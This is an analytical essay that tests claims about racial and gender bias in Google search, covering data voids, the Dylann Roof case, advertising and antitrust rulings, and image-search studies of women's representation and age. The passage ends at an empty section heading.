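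Breaking news can quickly create a data void, in which many people search for a term that has few relevant results. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a Baptist church in Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, and people who had never heard of the place began searching for it. Before journalists had published much, activists used Twitter and Reddit to tie the town's name to "Antifa", the left-wing movement. Within hours the word appeared in search suggestions, and Newsweek ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media. Search engines cut the headline short, so readers saw the accusation without the attribution.

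Other data voids last for years because almost nobody outside one group publishes pages using the term. Golebiewski and boyd count "black on white crime" among these, since hardly anyone outside white supremacist circles made websites using the phrase. Most people who write about crime have no reason to group it that way, because most violent crime takes place between people of the same race, as Colorlines' *How Google Search Can Serve Up Racist Results* explains. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* adds that the people who built up new terms in this way wanted a set of pages that would lead curious readers from one to the next, and were not necessarily steering them to a single website.

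"Black girls" only partly fits this description. The phrase was common and appeared on many pages, so the engine had plenty of data. In 2011 it may not have had enough well-linked pages that used those exact words about actual girls. Groups such as Black Girls Code and Black Girls Rock! have the phrase in their names, and both were on the first page of results by 2018. Their growth may have pushed pornography down, or Google may have changed its ranking. The results alone aren't enough to tell which.

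Golebiewski and boyd warn that deleting bad pages does not fill a void, because new bad pages can replace them until somebody writes something better. After 2015, extensive press coverage of "black on white crime" gave search engines other pages to show. White nationalists began to promote a different phrase, "white victims of crimes by blacks".

### Dylann Roof

The press took up that phrase because of a massacre. On 17 June 2015 Dylann Roof, a 21-year-old white man, joined a Bible-study group at Emanuel African Methodist Episcopal Church in Charleston, South Carolina, and shot dead nine of the Black worshippers. Hours earlier he had uploaded a manifesto to his website. He wrote that the case of Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black teenager whom George Zimmerman had shot dead in 2012, led him to type "black on White crime" into Google. "I have never been the same since that day", he wrote. By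 his account, the first site he came to was that of the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist organisation, which had page after page about murders of white people.

Roof told the FBI much the same after his arrest. He had looked up Martin and read the Wikipedia article, and then "for some reason it made me type in the words". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Roof* (2021) recounts that he also told agents he "had to do it" because Black people were killing white people every day. He was wrong to see Black people as the main threat to white people's lives. According to FBI figures cited in the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Dylann Roof murdered nine people because of a lie about 'black-on-white crime'* (2018), other white people killed 82% of white homicide victims, and Black people killed 15%.

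Noble (2017) wrote that Google led Roof to lies that "bolstered his already racist outlook", rather than to crime statistics or scholarship on race. This conclusion is fairly careful, since "already" implies that search strengthened his racism but did not create it. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks hate groups, made a much stronger causal claim in its title. Roof's lawyer, David Bruck, also made a much stronger claim, telling the jury that every bit of his client's motivation came from the internet. But Bruck was trying to save Roof from execution, so he had good reason to shift the blame.

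Nobody can check what Roof saw, because court documents suggest only that he made the search around 2013 and no public archive keeps old rankings. When NPR ran searches for the phrase more than three years later, a post from the conservative site Daily Wire ranked first and the racist site New Nation News second. The first page also included the white supremacist magazine American Renaissance and a forum on the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer, but nothing from the Council. These results make Roof's account plausible. But NPR searched after his crime had made the phrase famous, so neither the results nor the suggestions it recorded can establish what he saw.

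Roof also had a motive to present his views in the manifesto as the result of learning plain facts, because he wanted the public to treat the murders as a political act. He fought his own lawyers to keep evidence about his mental health out of the trial because "it discredits the reason why I did the crime". Experts disagreed about his mental health. The court's psychiatrist, James Ballenger, found deep racial prejudice and no psychosis, while defence experts diagnosed autism and saw signs of a psychotic disorder. A priest who had spent about 100 hours with Roof said he could explain the crime only by mental illness. The judges had to decide whether Roof was fit to stand trial, not what caused the murders, so their decision does not settle what part Google played.

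Even an honest account from Roof would not prove that search caused the crime. Other people must have typed the same words and read the same sites without killing anyone. Roof complained in the manifesto that nobody was "doing anything but talking on the internet". To show that the results made violence more likely, a researcher would have to compare people who saw the hate sites with similar people who made the same search and saw something else. Another difficulty is that "black on white crime" was a white supremacist phrase, so Roof had either met the idea before he searched or picked it up from a suggestion.

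Noble has better evidence for the "black girls" search than for the Roof case, because she saved the "black girls" results page. The Roof case is her most alarming, and Pacific Standard's *Dylann Roof's Fateful Google Search* calls it perhaps her most compelling. It does support the claim that someone who asked Google a loaded question about race could get an answer written largely by hate groups, with no warning about who they were.

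Google's spokesperson told NPR that search reflects what is available on the internet, and that the company removes pages only in limited cases such as illegal content, malware and spam. That fairly describes a data void, but it doesn't explain the order of the results. NPR also found an article from The Root, a Black news site, on the same first page, so Google had at least one critical page available and ranked New Nation News above it. In May 2018, Golebiewski and boyd still called the first pages of the major search engines "very problematic", but by June the Southern Poverty Law Center was reporting that Google had cleaned up the results since the center exposed them.

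### Ranking in 2025 and 2026

Modern ranking depends much less on exact words. Search Engine Roundtable lists the systems Google says it uses, including several language-understanding models. RankBrain relates words to concepts, neural matching compares the concepts in a query with those in a page, and BERT interprets how combining words changes their meaning. All three help rank results, according to Google's *How AI powers great search results*. An engine with these tools can match "black girls" to a page about Black teenagers at school that never uses the phrase, so the pornography trade gains less from repeating it. However, the models learn from existing text, so they can also learn the phrase's pornographic meaning.

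Google also pays people outside the company to rate samples of results against written guidelines. Engineers use these quality raters' scores to decide whether a proposed change makes the results better, but the raters do not move individual pages up or down. The ratings give Google a standard other than popularity, because a rater can mark pornography as a poor answer to "black girls" even if most people who type the phrase would click on it.

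The older causes remain. PageRank has changed a great deal since 1998, but Google's guide to ranking systems still lists it as part of the core, so links are still worth buying. Clicks still reflect what the majority wants, and autocomplete still draws on what people have typed, though its suggestions now pass through more filters. Data voids are probably the hardest problem to fix, since a better language model cannot retrieve a good page that nobody has written. Raters can offer only limited help with voids, because they see just a sample of queries and voids mostly occur in rare ones.

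## Does advertising money shape the results?

Advertising money affects what Google shows, but no public evidence indicates that it put pornography at the top of the results for "black girls". Noble places Google's economic interest at the core of her argument, and her first chapter makes four different claims about it:

1. Payment can raise a page's organic rank.
2. Google's advertising system influences its organic ranking.
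3. Google favours its own services over those of its rivals.
4. Because Google lives on advertising, it looks after what earns money and neglects the rest.

The evidence is much better for the claims about Google's own services and its priorities than for the claims about payment and ranking.

### The keyword auction

Google sells sponsored listings by auction. An advertiser chooses the keywords it wants to appear against, sets a daily budget and names the most it will pay for a click. Whenever someone types a matching query, Google's software runs an auction among the advertisers, and the winners pay only if the user clicks.

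Google weighs each bid by how likely viewers are to click the advertisement, along with other measures of its quality, because an advertisement that nobody clicks earns Google nothing. The highest bidder therefore does not always win. Suppose that florist A bids $2 a click and Google expects 5% of viewers to click, while florist B bids $3 and Google expects 2%. For every 100 viewers, A's bid is worth $10 and B's is worth $6, so A gets the higher place. In a simple version of the auction, A then pays only enough to match B, which is $1.20 a click (five clicks at $1.20 make $6).

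Noble describes the bidding correctly but then mistakenly calls it "an essential part of how PageRank prioritizes ads on a page". PageRank scores web pages by their links, while the auction places the advertisements, so Google orders the two lists on a results page differently. Noble herself explains a few pages earlier that search engine optimisation affects web results and not paid advertising. She goes on to write that results that don't look like advertising "are in fact influenced by the advertising algorithm", without giving evidence there.

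The ad auction can itself produce bias. In 2013, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that searches for names typical of Black Americans were more likely to bring up ads for arrest records. But Noble's main example concerns the organic results, so the question is whether advertising money affects those too.

### Can anyone buy a higher organic rank?

Google tells website owners that it does not accept payment to rank a page higher, whether or not they advertise. A company's word about itself is weak evidence, but two other facts support the claim. American government lawyers spent years going through Google's internal documents for an antitrust case, and the judge's long 2024 ruling contains no finding that Google sold places in its organic (unpaid) results. The fall of pornography in the results for "black girls" also counts against such sales. It stopped dominating those results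 in 2012, but Google accepted some advertisements for sexually explicit sites until 2014. If those advertisers had been paying for organic rank, Google took it away while they were still customers.

A search engine called OpenText reportedly sold companies the top position for particular queries, according to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998), the paper in which Google's founders described their prototype. The practice caused an uproar, and OpenText soon stopped being a viable search engine. In a 2005 Pew survey that Noble cites, 45% of search users said they would stop using engines that were not clear about paid results.

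That threat works only if people notice, and many would not. Noble also cites Pew figures in which 62% of search users did not know the difference between paid and unpaid results, and only 8% could always tell them apart. This gives her a better argument than the one about rank. Advertisements often appear above the organic results, so an advertiser can buy what looks like the top result to anyone who cannot tell the two apart.

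A company can also spend money to raise a page's organic rank, even though Google doesn't sell that rank. It can pay for SEO, or it can advertise widely to get more visitors, some of whom will link to its site or search for it by name.

### The Markup's test of Keyword Planner

The best evidence about Google's advertising system and the phrase "black girls" comes from 2020, eight years after pornography left the top of the search results. Leon Yin and Aaron Sankin of The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology companies, entered "Black girls" into Google's Keyword Planner and got 435 suggested keywords. Google's filter marked 203 of them, or 47%, as "adult ideas".

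Many of the other 232 suggestions would also have led to pornography. The filter had let through explicit phrases and the name of a white pornographic actress. "Latina girls", "Asian girls" and searches for boys of the same ethnicities also produced mostly pornographic suggestions. "White girls" and "White boys" produced no suggestions at all.

Google spokesperson Suzanne Blackburn called the language offensive and said the company's filters had not worked as intended. She added that Google would not necessarily have approved advertisements that used the suggested keywords. Google removed the terms, and soon the tool seemed to return nothing for any combination of a race or ethnicity with "girls" or "boys". The company did not explain why "White girls" had returned nothing before the removal.

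The Markup concluded that Google's systems had equated people of colour with "objectified sexualization" while exempting white people. That fairly describes what an advertiser would have seen, but Google's data may still have linked pornographic terms to "white girls", since pornographers use that phrase too. After the reporters contacted Google, the other phrases returned the same empty list as "White girls", so a likely explanation is that Google had already blocked the white terms. If so, somebody at Google had dealt with the problem for white children and not for anyone else, which would support Noble's view about whom the company thinks of first. Nobody outside Google knows whether this happened.

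LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, put much of the blame on a shortage of other material, telling The Markup that there was "just not enough editorial content" for Google to find and display. She said that Google was reflecting what was on the internet, and that pornography companies had probably done more to create content it could connect with "Black girls" than people writing for young Black women had. She wanted Google to change the tool, but also wanted Black-owned businesses and other publishers to produce more content and choose better keywords.

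Shambo's explanation probably accounts for part of the list, because Keyword Planner's associations have to come from somewhere. It can't explain why one list was empty and another had 435 entries, and it doesn't excuse a filter that let through obvious pornography. Noble answered that there were all kinds of Black communities online, and that search engines "didn't quite seem to sync up with that". Both may be right, since a community can be active on social media and still publish few pages that match an advertiser's keywords.

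Keyword Planner, Google's tool for advertisers, is weak evidence that advertising influences the organic ranking. By 2020 an ordinary search for "Black girls" brought up groups such as Black Girls Code, while Keyword Planner still connected the phrase with pornography. If the tool had strongly influenced the ranking, pornography would probably have stayed in the results too. More likely, both systems had learned from the same web pages and searches, and Google had corrected only the search results, which had embarrassed it. Julia Angwin, The Markup's editor, similarly concluded in *Can Big Tech Fix Its Racist Algorithms?* (2020) that Google had cleaned up its search results without fixing the underlying problem.

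It is also hard to see how Google profited from these suggestions. They included terms it might not have let anyone advertise against, and they made the tool less useful to businesses that wanted to sell books or hair products to Black teenagers. Noble told The Markup that she was not sure most of Google's engineers knew "what part of the code to fix". Her comment suggests that Google failed to understand its own systems, not that it biased them for profit.

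### Google's own services

There is strong evidence that Google has favoured its own services. Noble prints a 2010 example in which Google's properties come first in the results, and the European Commission examined the practice at length before fining Google €2.42 billion.

The case concerned comparison shopping, in which a website gathers prices for a product from many shops. The Commission found that Google placed its own comparison service at or near the top of the page, in a box with pictures, and exempted it from the ranking rules that pushed similar sites down. Even the highest-placed rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results. Visits to Google's service in the United Kingdom rose 45-fold after the special treatment began there, while visits to some rivals suddenly fell by as much as 85%. The quality of Google's service is unlikely to explain the increase, because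 an earlier version called Froogle had done badly without the special placement.

Google replied that shoppers liked seeing products with pictures and prices, and that the Commission had ignored competition from Amazon. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021, although it found that the Commission had not proved any harm to competition in general search. The EU's highest court dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024.

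American authorities examined similar conduct and allowed it. The Federal Trade Commission closed an investigation in 2013 after concluding that Google could plausibly justify the changes as improvements to its results. In 2023 Judge Amit Mehta dismissed before trial a group of states' claim that Google had unfairly limited the visibility of specialised sites such as Yelp and Expedia. The European and American decisions differ mainly over whether the conduct harmed competition, and they leave little doubt that Google displays its own services prominently.

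In the shopping case, money also changed what appeared on the page. In 2012, Google began charging merchants to appear in its shopping results, which had been free. Someone searching for a kettle then saw paid listings where unpaid ones had been.

So Noble is right that Google has used its results page to help its own business. But none of these cases involved a query about a group of people, and Google had no pornographic site of its own to promote. The cases show that the company was willing to skew its results when it had a clear interest in doing so, and nobody has identified such an interest in the results for "black girls".

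### Brin and Page's warning

Noble draws heavily on an appendix to Brin and Page's 1998 paper, which they wrote as doctoral students at Stanford. They expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". When they searched their prototype for "cellular phone", one of the top results was a study of how phones distract drivers. They wrote that a search engine that took money from phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

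Brin and Page thought that small biases could survive in the market because even experts find search engines hard to evaluate. An engine might slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and lower those of competitors. They also thought advertising gave engines a reason to keep their unpaid results poor. One major engine did not return a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name, and the airline had bought an expensive advertisement for that query. A better engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary. Brin and Page concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and run by academics.

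Noble treats this passage by Google's founders as a roadmap of what followed, but it was a prediction about incentives, made before Google had sold an advertisement. Their reasoning also implies the opposite of what happened in Noble's main example. A pornographer whose site already comes first for "black girls" has little reason to buy an advertisement beside it, just as the airline would not have needed one if its home page had appeared. A search company trying to earn as much as possible from pornographers would have ranked them lower and sold them the space above the results.

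### What the antitrust case revealed

The claim about priorities is harder to test, because it concerns what Google neglected to do. The best evidence comes from *United States v. Google*, which the Justice Department brought in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertisements by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine on their devices and browsers. Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults* notes that he found no monopoly in search advertising as a whole, where Amazon and Walmart also compete.

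According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), Google paid more than $26 billion for default placement in 2021 and handled almost 90% of American search queries. Google uses click data from those searches throughout its system, including in ranking. Thirteen months of Google's user data equalled more than 17 years of Bing's, so rivals had much less to learn from, especially about rare queries. The payments brought in users, whose clicks improved the results and helped keep other users from leaving.

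The judge also described a 2020 Google study, which indicated that the company would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. This seriously weakens Goldman's argument that the market limits bias because unhappy searchers will switch. If Google can lower the quality of all its results without losing money, it can also neglect a two-word query about Black girls without losing money. However, the study does not show that Google made its results worse. In the same ruling, the judge called Google the industry's highest-quality search engine and credited its engineers for much of its success.

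Emails released in the case show some of the pressure on those engineers. In early 2019, when it looked like advertising revenue might miss its target, Google's advertising executives looked to the search team for help. Ben Gomes, then the head of search, complained that his team was getting more involved with advertising than was good for the product. Google has since said that its advertising systems do not affect the organic results. The emails don't contradict that, but they show that advertising executives brought their revenue concerns to the people who decided what the search team should work on.

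The ruling gives less support to another of Noble's suggestions, that Google arguably works in the interests of "its most influential paid advertisers". *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of U.S. Department of Justice slides quoting the ruling, includes the court's finding that Google "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level" for advertisers. Advertisers also received less information about the searches that triggered their ads, and could no longer opt out of keyword matching.

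One of Google's methods for raising prices, called squashing, made the runner-up in an auction look more competitive than it was. If Google treated florist B's expected click rate as 3% instead of 2%, B's bid would be worth $9 per 100 viewers, and A would have to pay $1.80 a click rather than $1.20. The searcher would see the same advertisements in the same order. Google gained at its advertisers' expense, which fits Noble's broader claim about Google's economic interests better than her remark about influential advertisers.

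None of this evidence is about race or sex. Neglect is the most plausible link between it and Noble's findings. Google earns its money from searches for things like insurance and flights, and a girl's search for girls like herself is worth little to advertisers. A company with no serious rival could leave bad results for such a query in place for years, until someone embarrassed it. The histories of both the search results and Keyword Planner fit that pattern, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that engineers who handle billions of queries miss many problems until somebody complains. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know how quickly Google fixed comparable faults in lucrative and unprofitable queries, and only Google has those records.

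### The remedies

Judge Mehta held a three-week hearing on remedies in spring 2025 and issued his decision that September. His *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) rejected the government's request that Google sell its Chrome browser. He barred exclusive distribution deals but let Google keep paying for default placement, and he ordered it to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. Google must also disclose important changes to its advertising auctions, as PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* reports. The final judgment followed on 5 December 2025.

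In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) argued that the punishment did not match the offence. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs supporting the government, but he accepted that Google first won its users by building a better search engine.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the ruling, and MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The states want a ban on payments for default placement. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports their argument that, without a ban, Google can use the profits of its illegal conduct to buy future defaults. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according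 to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

If the remedies survive and produce a strong rival, Google will have more reason to worry about results that drive people away. It is less certain that someone in Noble's position would benefit, because a rival that learns from Google's click data will also pick up the majority's preferences and could begin with the same fault.

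## Do search results distort society or only mirror it?

Search results partly mirror society and partly distort it. Google's image results reflect real differences between jobs, showing mostly men for "plumber" and mostly women for "nurse". But on average the share of women in the images is lower than in the jobs themselves, and the images show women as younger than men, although the American workforce has no such age gap. Most of these distortions are small. Researchers have measured them much more thoroughly for women at work than for race or sexualised results, which were Noble's main subjects.

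### The mirror defence

The mirror defence is that a search engine only reflects what people publish and want to see, so anyone who dislikes the results should blame society. Google's spokesperson gave NPR a short version of this argument when reporters asked about the search Dylann Roof described.

A strong argument that search results only mirror society is that a search engine cannot show pictures that nobody has taken. If picture agencies mostly photograph male surgeons, even a perfect ranking system will find few pictures of female surgeons.

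Users' preferences also push search results toward stereotypes. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) showed people sets of eight images for an occupation, with varying shares of women, and asked them to pick one image for a business presentation. People were more likely to pick a man for a job that mostly men do, and a woman for a job that mostly women do. They also rated the whole set more highly when it fitted the stereotype. The preference remained after the researchers allowed for how competent or provocative each person looked. A search engine that learns from clicks will therefore tend to learn stereotypes, regardless of what its engineers believe.

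Defenders of search engines can also appeal to accuracy. Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in various jobs, and the true shares accounted for about 72% of the variation in their estimates. If common beliefs about jobs are roughly right, search results that showed equal numbers of male and female plumbers would distort reality.

This is a serious argument, but "mirror" is vague. Results might reflect the people who do a job, the pictures on the web or what searchers want, and these can differ. An engine that accurately reflects the pictures on the web may badly misrepresent the people who do the job.

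### How to test for distortion

To test the defence, a researcher chooses a benchmark, counts the people in the results and subtracts:

gap = share in the results − share in the benchmark

Suppose women make up 40% of an occupation, but only 25 of the first 100 image results for it show women. The gap between the search results and the workforce is 25 − 40 = −15 percentage points. The table also compares the same 25% with other benchmarks, using made-up figures for the pictures on the web and for searchers' guesses.

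| Benchmark | Women in the benchmark | Gap in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who do the job | 40% | −15 | The images show too few women |
| Pictures of the job on the web | 25% | 0 | The engine passes on the web's own tilt |
| Searchers' guesses | 20% | +5 | The images show more women than people expect |
| Equal numbers | 50% | −25 | The images fall well short of equality |

Someone who treats the images as information about the job would naturally compare them with its workforce, while someone who wants the images to encourage girls to enter the job would prefer equal numbers of men and women. The data cannot show which benchmark is right.

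A researcher who knew which pictures were on the web could also separate the publishers' share of the gap from the search engine's. If women appeared in 30% of the available pictures, −10 of the −15 points would come from the people who publish pictures and −5 from the engine that ranks them. Hardly anyone outside the search companies can make this calculation, because there is no full count of the pictures Google could have shown. Most studies measure only the total gap, so they can show that results differ from society but not who is responsible.

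Amplification means that a system shows a larger difference between groups than the benchmark does. In the example, men outnumber women by 20 points in the job and by 50 points in the images, so the images amplify the difference. But if women made up 85% of a job and 75% of its images, the images would show too few women and still make the job look more balanced than it is. A study can therefore find that images show too few women without finding that they exaggerate stereotypes, or the reverse.

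Chance can also make women look underrepresented, especially in a small sample. If Google picked 100 workers at random from an occupation that is 40% female, it would get 25 women or fewer only about once in a thousand tries. If it picked eight, it would get two women or fewer about a third of the time. One screen of results is therefore weak evidence of a numerical gap, although it can be good evidence that a page is insulting.

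The best-known real example is the search for "CEO". *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a University of Washington study, found that women appeared in 11% of Google's images for the term but made up 27% of American chief executives. *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018), a Pew Research Center study by Lam, Broderick and colleagues, found similar figures for "chief executive", with women at 10% in the images and 28% in the job. But Pew also reported that women ran only 4.8% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in America. Someone who takes "CEO" to mean the head of a very large company could say that Google showed about twice as many women as it should have.

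### Pictures of people at work

In the first careful count, Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013 and had three people label each image by sex. They dropped searches that would have confused the count, such as "hairdresser", which brought up clients as well as workers, and "dishwasher", which brought up machines. That left 45 occupations to compare with employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

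For a job with equal numbers of men and women, they estimated that the images would show about 45% women, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.9% to 48.2%. They also found signs that the images exaggerated stereotypes, pushing mostly male jobs further towards men and mostly female jobs further towards women. That evidence was weaker, with a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The two effects added up in mostly male jobs but roughly cancelled out in mostly female jobs, where the images came close to the true share of women.

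Two later studies in the table, *An Image of Society* (Metaxa, Gan and colleagues, 2021) and *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), found a gap in the same direction.

| Study | Women in the jobs | Women in the images | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | 50% | 45% | −5 |
| Lam and colleagues | 46% | 40% | −6 |
| Metaxa and colleagues | 50% | 42% | −8 |
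| Guilbeault and colleagues | 46% | 42.5% | −3.5 |

These studies covered different occupations and used different methods, so the table cannot show whether Google got better or worse. But the results make it hard to dismiss the shortage of women as a quirk of one sample.

Individual jobs varied a lot around the averages. Of the 105 jobs that Lam and colleagues studied, women were less common in the images than in the workforce for 57% and more common for 42%. Ten jobs accounted for much of the shortage, with an average gap of 33 points, compared with 12 points in the other jobs where women were underrepresented.

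Pew also found evidence that image searches do not exaggerate sex imbalances in jobs. One sex held at least 80% of the positions in 38% of the jobs, but only 21% of the image searches were as lopsided. Women were 2% of plumbers but 9% of the people in plumber images, and 6% of truck drivers but 15% of the people in truck driver images.

This finding is less certain than it looks, because Pew labeled the images with software that was right only 88% of the time on a sample of search results. If the software mislabeled men and women equally often, it would count 12% women in a set of pictures containing only men, so the extra female plumbers may all be errors. On the same assumption, the true share of women across all the images would be about 37%, not 40%, and the overall shortage of women would be larger than Pew reported.

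Guilbeault and colleagues ran a much larger study. In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 kinds of people, from "doctor" to "neighbour", and hired 6,392 people to label the faces. They scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For the 685 occupations they could match with government figures, the average was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the workforce, a difference of 0.07, which equals the 3.5 points in the table.

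They also compared the images with text, using a program that had learned from Google News how closely each job's name is associated with words such as "she" and "he". The average score for text was 0, and they concluded that images are more biased. Text does look better if the benchmark is equality, but against the workforce figure of 0.08, text was too female by slightly more than the images were too male. The text score also measures associations between words rather than counting people, so it is only loosely comparable with the image and workforce figures.

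Another of their comparisons supports the mirror defence. They asked 2,500 people which sex they expected in each category, and Google's images closely matched the answers, being only 0.025 more male. Personal blogs were the most common source of the images, followed by business, news and stock-photo sites, and the researchers thought that bloggers' choices and audiences' tastes explained part of the tilt. None of these counts shows how much of that tilt Google's ranking added.

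### The same word on different engines and in different countries

In March 2021, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues studied ranking by sending the same word at once to Google, Bing, the Russian engine Yandex and the Chinese engine Baidu (*Representativeness and face-ism*, 2022). They ran 240 automated browsers from London, Ohio and California, searched only in English, and cleared the browsing data before each search.

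For "person", Google showed roughly equal numbers of women and men. The odds ratios in the paper imply that women made up about a third of the faces on Bing, a sixth on Yandex and two-thirds on Baidu. (The paper puts men at four times as likely as women to appear on Bing, but this overstates the gap. Its ratio divides the odds of seeing a woman by the odds of seeing a man, which counts the same difference twice.)

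Yandex and Baidu mainly serve other countries, so their results for an English word may be unusual. The difference between Google and Bing is harder to explain if search results only mirror society, since both index the English-language web and were searched for the same word from the same places in the same week. Their users and indexes differ somewhat, but at least one of them must have done more than reflect the web as it is.

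When the researchers searched for "intelligent person", the share of women in Google's results fell to about 30%. They suspected that Google had corrected the results for "person" but not for other searches. This would fit Noble's complaint that the company fixes embarrassing cases one at a time, but the study has no results from before the supposed correction. On Yandex, adding "intelligent" slightly raised the share of women, which is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from Google to other search engines.

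Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, used only Google and varied the country. They searched for images of a "person" in each country's main language, through a connection that made the search appear to come from that country. They then compared the share of men in the first 100 images with an index of gender inequality in work, education, health and political power.

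The more unequal countries had more men in their search results. The correlation was 0.47 across 37 countries, and 0.50 when the researchers repeated the study three months later with 52 countries. Inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries. The results were about 90% men in Hungary and Turkey, roughly balanced in Iceland and Finland, and about 70% women in Belgium.

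This partly supports the mirror defence, because the results do follow society. But about half the people in Hungary and Turkey are women, so a page with 90% men misrepresents the population. The results seem to reflect men's greater power and prominence instead. Even that is uncertain, because speakers of different languages may use their words for "person" differently. The results also varied considerably between the two rounds, with a correlation of only 0.60 for the countries in both.

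Google's data about the individual searcher might be another cause, as Ryan Burns suggested in his review of Noble's book. In *Search Engine Gender Bias*, Wijnhoven and van Haren (2021) asked 102 volunteers to search for "job openings near me" and "how to become involved in politics" on Google, which uses personal profiles, and on DuckDuckGo, which does not. They concluded that Google's profiling does not reinforce gender stereotypes, but their results are more mixed. Google showed traditionally female jobs to both sexes, though significantly more so to women, while for politics it pointed women towards powerful positions even more than it did men. The volunteers came from two students' social networks, so the study cannot settle the matter. Guilbeault and colleagues give better evidence that results can be tilted without profiling, since they found a tilt using new accounts with no search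 history.

### Do the results change what people believe?

A gap of a few percentage points in search results matters mainly if people learn from them. Kay and colleagues tested whether they do by asking people to estimate the share of women in a job, then, two weeks later, showing them image results with an altered share of women and asking again. For every 10 extra points of women in the results, the second estimate rose by about 0.7 points. The researchers described this as a shift of about 7%, a figure other papers repeat, which makes the effect sound bigger than it was. In the worked example, images that underrepresented women by 15 points would lower estimates by about one point.

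Vlasceanu and Amodio found much larger effects in three experiments with 395 people in total. They chose trades that few Americans know, such as peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter), and made pages of image results for them. Among people who saw a page with 90% men, 31% of answers named a woman as the more likely member of the trade, compared with 58% among those who saw equal numbers of men and women. People who had seen the mostly male page were also more likely to hire the man when choosing between a male and a female applicant. Pages with 70% women shifted both opinion and hiring toward women.

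Prior knowledge probably explains the difference between the two studies. Everyone has met nurses and seen police officers, so a page of pictures adds little, but most people have only the pictures to tell them what a peruker looks like. The hiring decision was imaginary, though, and came straight after the pictures, whereas a real employer would have a CV, an interview and some idea of the job. The researchers describe a cycle in which inequality shapes search results, which then reinforce inequality. Their experiments support the claim that search results influence individual judgments, but no participant hired a real person or changed what Google showed.

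Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether pictures have more influence than text. They had 423 Americans search for occupations on either Google Images or Google News, upload what they found and say which sex they associated with each job. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. On a scale of strength from 0 to 1, people who searched for pictures reported associations 0.06 stronger than either other group, while those who read news text did not differ from the control group. The effect was much larger for some jobs. On a scale where negative numbers mean female, people who read about models rated the job −0.32, and people who searched for pictures rated it −0.62. The researchers also tried to measure unconscious bias, but call those results only suggestive.

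In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge recent news articles and encouraged some of them to check the articles online first. Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles, and the effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources. This is close to the danger Noble saw in the Roof case. But the experiments covered news in general, so they do not show that search makes anyone more racist.

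Robertson and colleagues (2023) support the other side in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*. They recorded what Google showed volunteers around the 2018 and 2020 US elections, and what the volunteers then clicked on and read. The volunteers chose more partisan news than Google showed them. For political news, then, users' own choices seem to influence what they read more than Google does. It is unclear whether this applies to queries about groups of people, where a searcher may have no firm view.

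### Younger women and older men

The largest study of this kind, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men on all five. For Google, the people who labelled the faces sorted them into age bands such as 25–34 and 35–54, and placed women about a third of a band below men.

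Make-up and camera filters could make women look younger than they are, so the researchers also used photographs of celebrities whose ages were known. Women were 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia, so the pattern isn't just a matter of appearance. But the celebrity data reflect who becomes famous and at what age, which search engines don't determine.

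#### The census comparison

Age is useful for studying distortion because it can be measured objectively. American employment figures show no clear age difference between working women and working men. The researchers matched 867 occupations in their Google images with official job categories. In sales, natural resources and management, the age gap in the images was larger than in any year of the official figures. In production and services, working women were older than working men, but the images showed the men as older.

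This is stronger evidence of distortion than the counts of women in each job, because here the images sometimes show the reverse of the real pattern. But the comparison is fairly crude. Official figures for age and sex together existed only for five broad industries, so nobody could check individual occupations such as "banker". The researchers also weighted every occupation in an industry equally, while the official figures reflect the number of workers, so a tiny occupation could affect the images' average as much as a huge one.

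The paper's summary describes the age gap as "starkest" for jobs with higher status and earnings. That tendency exists, but the correlations are very small: 0.08 with how people rated a job's status, 0.11 with an official measure of prestige, 0.11 with earnings and 0.04 with the pay gap between men and women. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation, so a job's pay is almost no help in predicting the ages of the people in its pictures.

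#### The experiment

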